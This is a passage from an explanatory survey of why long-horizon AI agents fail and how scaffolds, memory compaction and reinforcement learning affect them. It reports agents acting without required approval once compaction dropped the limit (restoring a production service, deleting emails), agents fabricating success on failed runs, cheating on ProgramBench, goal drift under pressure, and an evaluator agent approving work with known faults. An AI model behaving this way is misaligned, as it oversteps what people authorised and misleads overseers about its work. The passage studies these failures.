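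Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs ended in failure, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the mistake. The effect of missing a mistake depended on the environment. In software repair, agents failed to catch the mistake by their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the error. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%.

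A wrong step was also 11 to 14 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one. This figure overstates how much one mistake causes the next, because wrong steps are more common in hard tasks and would cluster there anyway. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up through several weak decisions. The GPT-5 run, which had a single turning point, is therefore typical of a little over half of failures.

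The table shows how often Wang and colleagues (question answering) and Zhao and colleagues (command-line tasks) recorded each kind of failure.

| Failure | Question answering, 95 failed runs | Command-line tasks, 1,184 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false premise | no separate count | 31% |
| Ignoring a stated requirement | 52% | 15% |
| Repeating steps or a failed approach | 35% | 15% |
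| Leaving the task for a different one | 16% | no separate count |
| Stopping early or giving up | 23% | 18% |
| Checking too little or not at all | 46% | no separate count |
| Checking wrongly | 46% | no separate count |
| Fabricating success | no separate count | 26% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues gave each run about three labels, while Zhao and colleagues gave each run one root cause and one main behaviour after the point of no return, and counted fabricated success separately. The figures are also shares of failures, so a newer model may fail far less often and still show the same mixture.

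### Losing a constraint

Agents often break a rule they followed earlier in the same run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples of a web agent that stops enforcing a "new only" rule while shopping and an agent that forgets to use the main branch of a codebase.

Models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested both kinds of rule as conversations grew longer. Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B increasingly broke a rule against bullet points but still included a required status label nearly 100% of the time. Gemma 4 31B followed both rules throughout. The other models may have kept using the label because each labelled reply adds an example of the rule to the context, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show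 that they are forbidden. A supervisor who checked only the status labels would miss the violations of the other rule.

A scaffold can also delete a constraint when it compacts the conversation into a summary. In an experiment in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent had to restore a failing production service but needed the release owner's approval first. Agents never overstepped such limits when the summary kept them, but did so in 87% of cases when the summary left them out. Without the limits, agents still had the goal and a working way to reach it, but their context had no instruction to wait.

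### Why more text can hurt

Models can also do worse even when the whole history fits in the context window. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that 18 models performed worse on simple tasks as the input grew. But longer inputs usually contain more misleading material too, so a decline like this doesn't show that length is the cause.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from that of competing information. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and, at the end, asked the model for the code. The total length stayed fixed, but the surrounding text was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

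The reasoning behind the experiment comes from how models distribute attention, the weight they give to each earlier token when producing the next one. In simplified form, the share of attention that goes to the right sentence is

e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s is the score the model assigns to that sentence and the s_j are its scores for everything else. Suppose the right sentence scores 5. A thousand irrelevant tokens that score −3 each still leave it with about 75% of the attention. Four rival sentences that also score 5 leave it with 20%.

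Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered correctly at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. With competing sentences in the same positions, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the harm came from sentences that contradicted the right one by giving a rival code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested scored 97% to 100% without such sentences and 25% to 52% with at least one. The attention left on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, and length explained at most 8%.

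Part of that drop occurred because nothing in the text marked 4821 as the true code, and at 32,000 tokens about fifty other codes conflicted with it. An agent's log also contains contradictions, such as a file before and after an edit, but the latest version is usually the right one. Liu cites earlier work in which models asked for the latest value of an item became steadily less accurate as outdated values accumulated, so the problem remains even when the question has a clear answer.

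Liu's main experiment used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and much larger ones cope well with length alone. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lengthened a prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 by adding unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6, and neither drop was statistically significant. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.6% of the scored turns in a long session whether its context peaked at 78,000 tokens or at 654,000. Because this was a single session with a score near the maximum, the result could miss a small effect of length but not a large one.

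Agents still do worse on longer tasks, even when the amount of text is similar. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), the average score of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1% as tasks required a deeper chain of dependent repairs. The median prompt also grew, from 47,500 tokens to 107,500, but most of that growth came before the chain reached half its full depth, and scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar prompt sizes.

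Shortening the history can make performance worse. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly older models the same sequences of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history, presumably because later steps needed some of the missing information. The tasks were synthetic, and the models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents.

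### Repeating what has already failed

In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, a Gemini model had to create a shared folder at a fixed location and set permissions on it. It began its first command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error because sudo wasn't installed. Its next command had two parts. The first created the folder, and the second used sudo again to create a user group. The same error came back, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. But the first part must have worked, because the shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds.

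The agent used sudo again in its third command. It then said it would proceed without sudo, but its fourth command also included it. It eventually built the folder in the wrong place, under its own home directory. Its final check confirmed that the permissions there were correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents that kept repeating the same approach ran for a median of 17 steps after the point of no return. They accounted for 15% of failed runs but 29% of the steps wasted after that point. Agents that tried to fix the wrong problem accounted for even more of the wasted steps, 39%, and for 24% of failed runs. They changed what they were doing but kept the same mistaken diagnosis.

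Agents can also repeat work that succeeded if they lose the record of it. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history fail, and the scaffold kept only a short fragment of it. The agents redid completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

### Drift from the instruction

An agent drifts when it gradually departs from its goal even though the instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a simulated investment portfolio and a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agents also received news articles and emails from colleagues that favored the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score measures how much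 less of its budget an agent put into stocks that served its goal than it did without this pressure, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had goal drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plainly worded goal of maximizing profit. More forceful wording lowered the scores substantially. A harder test told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held.

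To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with the same amount of meaningless text, and drift mostly shrank. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

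*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning, Claude and Gemini generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and in the longest version of the temporary-goal test only GPT-5.1 did. A strong model that takes over a weaker model's unfinished work may therefore continue its drift.

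Some agents that appear to drift were given the wrong task at the start. In nine of the 15 runs that Wang and colleagues labelled as derailed, a managing agent passed its team a garbled or substituted task, and the team kept to it.

### Stopping early and claiming success

Whether stopping counts as a failure depends on when the agent stops. In 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent gave up, a median of two steps after the point of no return. By then, stopping and saying so was probably the best option left. In the other 82%, the agent kept working without making progress.

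Agents also stop gathering information too soon. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents tasks in environments of increasing size. Most models scored above 70% when the description of the environment took up 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising for most models, even though there was more to read.

Some runs end early for reasons unrelated to the agent. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of Wang and colleagues' source data, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and ended the run. In 25 of these, the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the one whose call failed in 21 of them.

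A false claim of success is harder to spot, because a failed run often looks finished. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software repair and command-line work ended on a step that looked correct on its own. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of fabricated successes began at or after the point of no return, so fabrication usually hides a failure rather than causing one. (Reward hacking, where an agent obtains a passing score by illegitimate means, is a separate problem.)

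Other models aren't yet good at catching these errors. Of six models given complete logs of failed runs, the best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of software runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% of command-line runs (GPT-5.5). Catching an error as it happens is harder. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs in progress and flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the agent could still recover.

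### Failing differently each time

An agent that attempts the same task repeatedly may fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two agents each fail 20% of a project's tests on average. The first always fails the same tests, so its incoherence is 0. The second fails each test one time in five, so its error on each test is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias squared and 0.16 is variance. Its incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

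Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and the software repairs in SWE-bench, with at least 30 attempts per question for most tests. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than the median were more inconsistent, although they scored about as well on average. Taking more actions may cause the inconsistency, but an attempt that goes wrong in an unusual way may also need more actions.

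Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because an action may change the world in ways the agent can't reset before trying again.

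## Memory, notes and scaffolds

Once a run's history no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold has to shorten it, have the agent keep records in files, or start a fresh session from a written handover.

### Compaction, step by step

Suppose an agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens. Its standing instructions, tool descriptions and task take up 10,000, and each step adds 2,000. The scaffold compacts the history into a summary when the total reaches 180,000, which happens after 85 steps. If the summary is 10,000 tokens long, the agent continues from 20,000 tokens and has room for 80 more steps before the next compaction. A run of 1,000 steps produces 2 million tokens of history, ten times the window's capacity, and needs 12 compactions.

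*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. After each step, OpenCode checks whether the number of tokens used has reached a threshold, which most scaffolds set at 90–95% of the context window. If it has, OpenCode asks the model to summarize its work so far, discards the history, and opens a fresh context containing the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. The user's original request survives only if the summary restates it.

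Other compaction methods keep more of the context. *AutoCompact* (2026) keeps the task word for word and lets the model compact early, once it has finished a stage of the work. *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps the latest few steps and never separates a command from its result.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards never reaches the model again, because from then on the scaffold sends only the compacted context. In the example, the last compaction comes at step 965, and its 10,000-token summary covers 1.93 million tokens of history. To appear in that summary, a detail from the first step has to survive twelve summaries, each written partly from the one before. If each summary kept it 95% of the time, it would have a 54% chance of still being there. In return, the model reads about 97 million prompt tokens over the whole run, compared with about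 a billion if a window could hold the entire history.

Salle and colleagues measured this kind of loss on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't read. The task states three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of an agent's context left out 0.92 of the three, and the tenth left out 1.93. About a third of the rules therefore lasted through ten summaries, whereas almost none would have if every summary had dropped surviving rules as often as the first did. One reason so many survived is that some models dropped far fewer rules than others. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, though, because it began before the first summary.

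### How much success a summary costs

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent finish from the summary in no more steps than the successful run had used from that point. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

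The results depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the findings exist only in the history, success fell from 52.9% when the researchers cut the run a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when they cut it at three quarters. In software repair, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because the edited files were still there. Agents given only the files from the three-quarter mark, with no summary, finished 71.9% of the repairs, compared with 15.6% for agents given the original files and the same number of steps.

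This test is stricter than ordinary use, because an agent that had to repeat a lost search could run out of steps, and the software runs averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no normal scaffold would compact. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, let agents continue more freely and found almost no loss. They compacted at thresholds from 6,000 to 36,000 tokens on six benchmarks. Compared with keeping the full history, success changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When they discarded the conversation after every action, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 70.0% with the full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped two points there and about three on Terminal-Bench.

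Those tasks were mostly short, however. The median full history in the single-action tests was at most 32,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about a run of twelve windows. Salle and colleagues tested longer runs. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Raising the threshold to as much as 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The PaperBench figures rest on three papers with two runs each, but they suggest that repeated compaction hurts weaker models more.

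Compaction loses the user's instructions about how to work more often than the requirements for what to build. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone. An agent can recover a forgotten feature by looking at its own files, but a limit such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

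The scaffold can store a user's constraints separately from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced that to 13. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints, while a separate program that extracted the constraints and attached them to each summary kept more than 90%. Twenty rules take up perhaps 600 tokens, so there is little reason to rely on the summary to preserve them.

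Developers have also trained models to work across compactions. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025) introduced the company's first model trained to do this. OpenAI saw the model work for more than 24 hours on internal tasks, with Codex compacting the session as needed. The announcement gives no success rate for runs of that length. The model scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 52.8% for its predecessor, but it ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

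### Notes, history and handovers

Files are stored outside the context window, so compaction doesn't affect them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) compares long-running agent work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. The proposed method uses two agents. An initializer agent turns a short request, such as building a copy of a workplace chat application, into a list of features, a progress file, a startup script and a Git repository. A coding agent then adds features over many sessions, updating the records for the next session as it goes. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk on the method, each feature has a flag showing whether its tests pass.

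Agents choose what goes in their notes, and they tend to leave out what didn't work. For scientific work, Anthropic advises recording failed approaches above all, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. Its sample entry, about a method for solving differential equations, begins "Tried using Tsit5 for the perturbation ODE, system is too stiff."

If the agent commits its files to Git after each piece of work, a later session can compare versions and return to one that worked. Git records changes to the files, but not actions outside them, such as renaming an account, or ideas that the agent rejected before writing any code.

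A scaffold can also save the entire history and let the agent look things up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a permanent log of every event and lets the model request any stretch of it, such as the events leading up to a particular action. Belcak and colleagues illustrate why this is needed with an agent that tosses coins and may later have to report any one of the results. The agent can record every result in a file, whereas a summary of fixed length would eventually run out of room.

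A saved history keeps everything, but the agent has to realize that it is missing something and know where to look. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where it was. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better on PaperBench than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Retrieval also uses up the context window. In the example, rereading 20 earlier steps would take 40,000 tokens, a quarter of the tokens available between compactions.

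A scaffold can also postpone compaction by deleting bulky tool results and keeping the rest. If 1,600 of the 2,000 tokens in each step are tool results and the scaffold keeps only the latest 40,000 tokens of them, the first compaction comes at about step 325 instead of step 85. The agent loses the contents of old files and search results, but it can often open the files again. But altering the earlier part of the prompt can prevent the provider from reusing its stored computation, as *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns, so a shorter prompt may cost more than a longer one.

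A scaffold can go further than compaction by ending the session and giving a fresh agent a document that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it had needed these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model showed "context anxiety", wrapping up work early as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but resets did. The fresh agent knows only what the handover document and the files contain, and each reset uses extra tokens, adds delay and makes the scaffold more complex to maintain. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early in the same scaffold, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight" for that model.

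### Checking inside the run

Records help an agent continue its work, but they can be wrong. The easiest way to check them is with a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer told Claude to write tests and run them continuously, using the source code of CLASS, an existing scientific program, as the reference. Claude could then find out during the run whether its own version disagreed with CLASS.

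A second model can review work that no test covers. By the formula for step errors, if an agent repairs 80% of its serious mistakes and a reviewer catches 60% of the rest, 8% get through instead of 20%, and the agent can complete tasks two and a half times as long at the same success rate. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same mistakes as the agent, which is doubtful when both are the same model.

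Anthropic's March 2026 post describes a three-agent system built with Claude Opus 4.5. A planner agent expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A builder agent worked through it one feature at a time, and an evaluator agent clicked through the running application to look for faults. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. If the builder fell short on any of the main measures, it had to continue working on that stage.

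The engineer compared this system with a single agent on a request for a program that makes simple video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a game that the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the engineer who built the system judged it.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic still found it easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

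With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the division into stages and had the evaluator check the application only at the end of each round of building. The new system spent about four hours and $124 building a browser-based music production program, including more than two hours of continuous work by the builder. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a recording button that did not record. But on tasks the newer model could already handle reliably, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense.

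### Splitting the work among agents

Suppose the 1,000-step run divides into 20 independent parts of 50 steps. Twenty agents could each do one part in a context that peaks at 110,000 tokens, so none would need to compact it. Together they would read about 59 million tokens instead of 97 million, and if they worked in parallel, the job would take about a twentieth of the time, plus the time needed to combine the results.

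The saving disappears quickly when the parts affect one another. If each agent needs a 2,000-token brief on each of the other 19 parts, that adds 38,000 tokens to every prompt. Over 20 agents and 50 steps, the briefs add another 38 million tokens, which uses up the whole saving even before agents tell one another about changes of plan. Agents that edit the same code also have to merge their changes. Anthropic reports that source control, the system that combines such changes, became its biggest development bottleneck as its merges per day grew more than tenfold.

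Errors still compound across the parts. If each of 20 parts has a 95% chance of success, all 20 succeed 36% of the time. Splitting helps when each part has its own test, because the scaffold can then repeat only the parts that failed. The person or agent dividing the work also has to describe each part correctly. Most of the derailed team runs described earlier failed because managing agents passed on garbled instructions.

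Searching is a good task to delegate to a subagent because the main agent needs only the answer, not the pages that led to it. Claude Code can start subagents to search code, according to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, instead uses subagents to choose each action. One suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and another group compares the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action. The task still advances one action at a time, so Triframe uses more computation on each decision without reducing the number of steps.

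The benefit of dividing work among roles also varies by model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that required browsing, reading files and running code. A team of a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop on the harder questions with Claude models, but not with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The three roles took turns on each question, so the experiment didn't test parallel work.

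### How much belongs to the scaffold

METR tested whether its plain scaffolds make its time-horizon estimates too low, as many suspect. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result, and GPT-5 in Triframe. In February 2026 it measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

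Each agent had a limit of 8 million tokens with Opus 4.5 and 16 million with GPT-5. Raising the limit for Claude Code to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The developers' scaffolds may still have been at a disadvantage, because people usually supervise them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR's adaptations of the two products were also imperfect, and it used GPT-5 rather than the version that OpenAI had specialized for Codex.

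*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. It also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup. A difference of several points between two scaffolds, each run once, may therefore be noise.

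Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept one scaffold and changed how it handled the history, with the context window limited to 20,480 tokens. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled.

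| Study | What changed | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | General scaffold or developer's own | No significant difference in time horizon | Not compared |
| Liu and Han | Three scaffolds, seven models | Mostly within 5 points on the larger task set; up to 14 points for one model on the hardest tasks | From under 10% to 3–4 times, depending on the model |
| Vats and Golev | Three scaffolds, two models | 0 to 8 points | Up to about 40 times the tokens per solved task |
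| *Harness or Model?* | Developer's own scaffold or neutral | No clear average difference | Neutral scaffold 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task |
| Starace | Three scaffolds, five models | Up to 28 points | Varied by model and scaffold |
| Lewis | Handling of history in a small window | 43 solved tasks rose to 72, out of 169 | Fewer prompt tokens per turn in a separate test with a wide window |

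The scaffold's effect on cost is clearer than its effect on success, although the fortyfold figure may partly reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Starace's 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes attempts affected by a software defect, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the difference doesn't come from the division of roles alone.

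Lewis found a large effect because a 20,480-token window forces the scaffold to choose what to keep almost from the start. The same settings also helped three other models. Liu and Han's biggest exceptions were particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because the model hit its output limit mid-reply and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

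The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of scaffold. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 10 or 11 with the weakest model and 36 or 37 with the strongest. Switching scaffolds changed no model's average by more than about seven tasks. The gap between leading models is much smaller, so a good scaffold could still change their order.

These comparisons are weakest for long runs, where memory should matter most. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks end before a large context window fills, so the scaffold rarely needs to compact the context. Salle and colleagues studied runs with many compactions in a single scaffold. No alternative method beat a plain summary by more than the margin of error, and some did worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin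 of error.

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the scaffold often limits task length. The controlled evidence supports this for small context windows and for particular mismatches between model and scaffold, but not for strong models on tasks that fit in their windows. Training also makes the effects of model and scaffold harder to separate. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the original models varied far less.

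## How models are trained to keep working

A scaffold has to work with a model's existing habits, including bad ones such as stopping early or repeating a command that just failed. Developers change those habits through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer uses the shop's discount bug as a training task. The verifier runs the shop's tests and scores a run 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The model tries to fix the bug eight times, starting from the same faulty code. It chooses its words partly at random, so the runs differ, and two of them pass. Each run's weight is its score minus the average score of 0.25, which gives 0.75 for a passing run and −0.25 for a failing one. Training then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine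 its output, so that it becomes slightly more likely to take the actions in the passing runs and slightly less likely to take those in the failing runs.

In its simplest form, the update increases

(1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄) log π(y_i),

where K is the number of runs, r_i is the score of run i, r̄ is the average score, and π(y_i) is the probability that the model gives to everything it wrote in run i. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used weights of this kind to train an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, as they explain in *GLM-5* (2026). Only the model's own text counts in the update. The output of commands doesn't, because the model didn't choose it.

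If all eight runs fail, every score equals the average, so every run gets zero weight and the update changes nothing. The same happens if all eight pass. The model therefore learns from a task only when some runs pass and others fail.

### What length does to the signal

Long tasks quickly fall outside that range. By the step-error formula, an agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps completes a 500-step task in about 0.7% of runs. A group of 64 runs then yields 0.42 successes on average, and about two groups in three contain none. Such an agent gets almost nothing from the training, even though it needs it more than a stronger agent does. At an error rate of 0.1%, 61% of runs succeed, or about 39 in 64.

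When some runs do succeed, a second problem remains, called credit assignment. log π(y_i) is a sum over all the steps in a run, and every step gets the run's weight. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a failed 500-step run contains about 1.3 such mistakes on average, but the update makes all 500 steps less probable. A successful run reinforces its detours along with its good decisions. These errors average out over enough runs, because good steps appear more often in runs that pass, but long runs take a lot of compute to collect.

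Longer tasks are often harder in other ways too. To isolate the effect of length, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Length alone made training severely unstable, which the researchers attributed to the same two causes, the difficulty of finding successful runs and of assigning credit within them.

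Long runs also take hours, and hardware sits idle if training waits for the slowest one. The GLM-5 developers therefore update the model while runs are still in progress, so one run may contain actions from several versions of the model. They discard a run if its oldest actions come from a version too far behind the current one, which presumably affects the longest runs most. They also exclude runs that failed because the test machine crashed, since scoring those as zero would teach the model to avoid good actions.

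### Short tasks first

If successes are too rare, one remedy is to start with tasks on which the model succeeds more often. Developers usually first train the model to imitate recorded runs (supervised fine-tuning), then give it tasks of increasing length.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, mainly on reproducing machine-learning papers in code, which can take an agent more than 12 hours per paper. They first trained it to imitate thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit for each run from two hours to four and then six. Another model scored whatever code existed at the deadline against a detailed checklist, so even an unfinished run earned a useful score.

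On PaperBench, the model scored 38.6 before training on the long runs and 55.9 after learning to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 57.3 under the two-hour limit, then to 58.7 under the four-hour limit and 62.6 under the six-hour limit. Imitation added 17 points and reinforcement learning added less than 7. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for as long under a single limit, so some of the gain at six hours may come from extra training rather than longer runs.

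Developers can also make long tasks by joining short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked simple problems into chains in which each problem depends on the one before, scored only the final answer, and automatically lengthened the chains during training. A model with 3 billion parameters became up to 2.9 times as accurate on long chains of school mathematics problems as the same model before this training or one trained in the ordinary way. It solved the chains in text, without tools or an environment to act in, so the experiment covers only part of what an agent does.

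A third approach reduces the number of decisions in a task without changing the task. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that two such methods, giving the agent actions that bundle several steps and breaking the goal into subgoals, each made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The step-error formula suggests why. If one action replaces five steps and is no more error-prone than a single step, a 500-step task becomes a 100-step one, and at a 1% error rate per step its success rate rises from 0.7% to 37%.

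GLM-5's training also went from short contexts to long ones in an earlier phase, when the model was still learning by predicting text. Its developers extended the context window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 200,000, using more recorded agent runs in the later stages. The last stage also improved the model's results on inputs short enough for the 128,000-token window.

### Credit for parts of a run

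Scoring each stage of a task separately can give runs different scores even when none finishes, so training can still update the model toward the better runs. Suppose the 500-step task has ten stages of 50 steps, each with its own check, and the agent errs on 1% of steps. On average, about 39 of 64 runs complete the first stage and 23 complete the second, but fewer than one completes all ten.

Somebody has to define those stages, and for many tasks the only check comes at the end. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide a single final score among the steps:

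- Some verifiers consist of many separate checks. *VICT* (2026) gives an action extra credit when the record shows that it led to a particular check passing. In the shop example, the edit to the refund code would get credit for the refund test.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the whole-run score with a comparison of individual steps. The method leans towards the step comparison where the model gave a low probability to its own response, on the theory that these were the real decisions. It had the highest success rates of the methods compared on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.
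- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) waits until the outcome is known and then estimates how much each action contributed to it.

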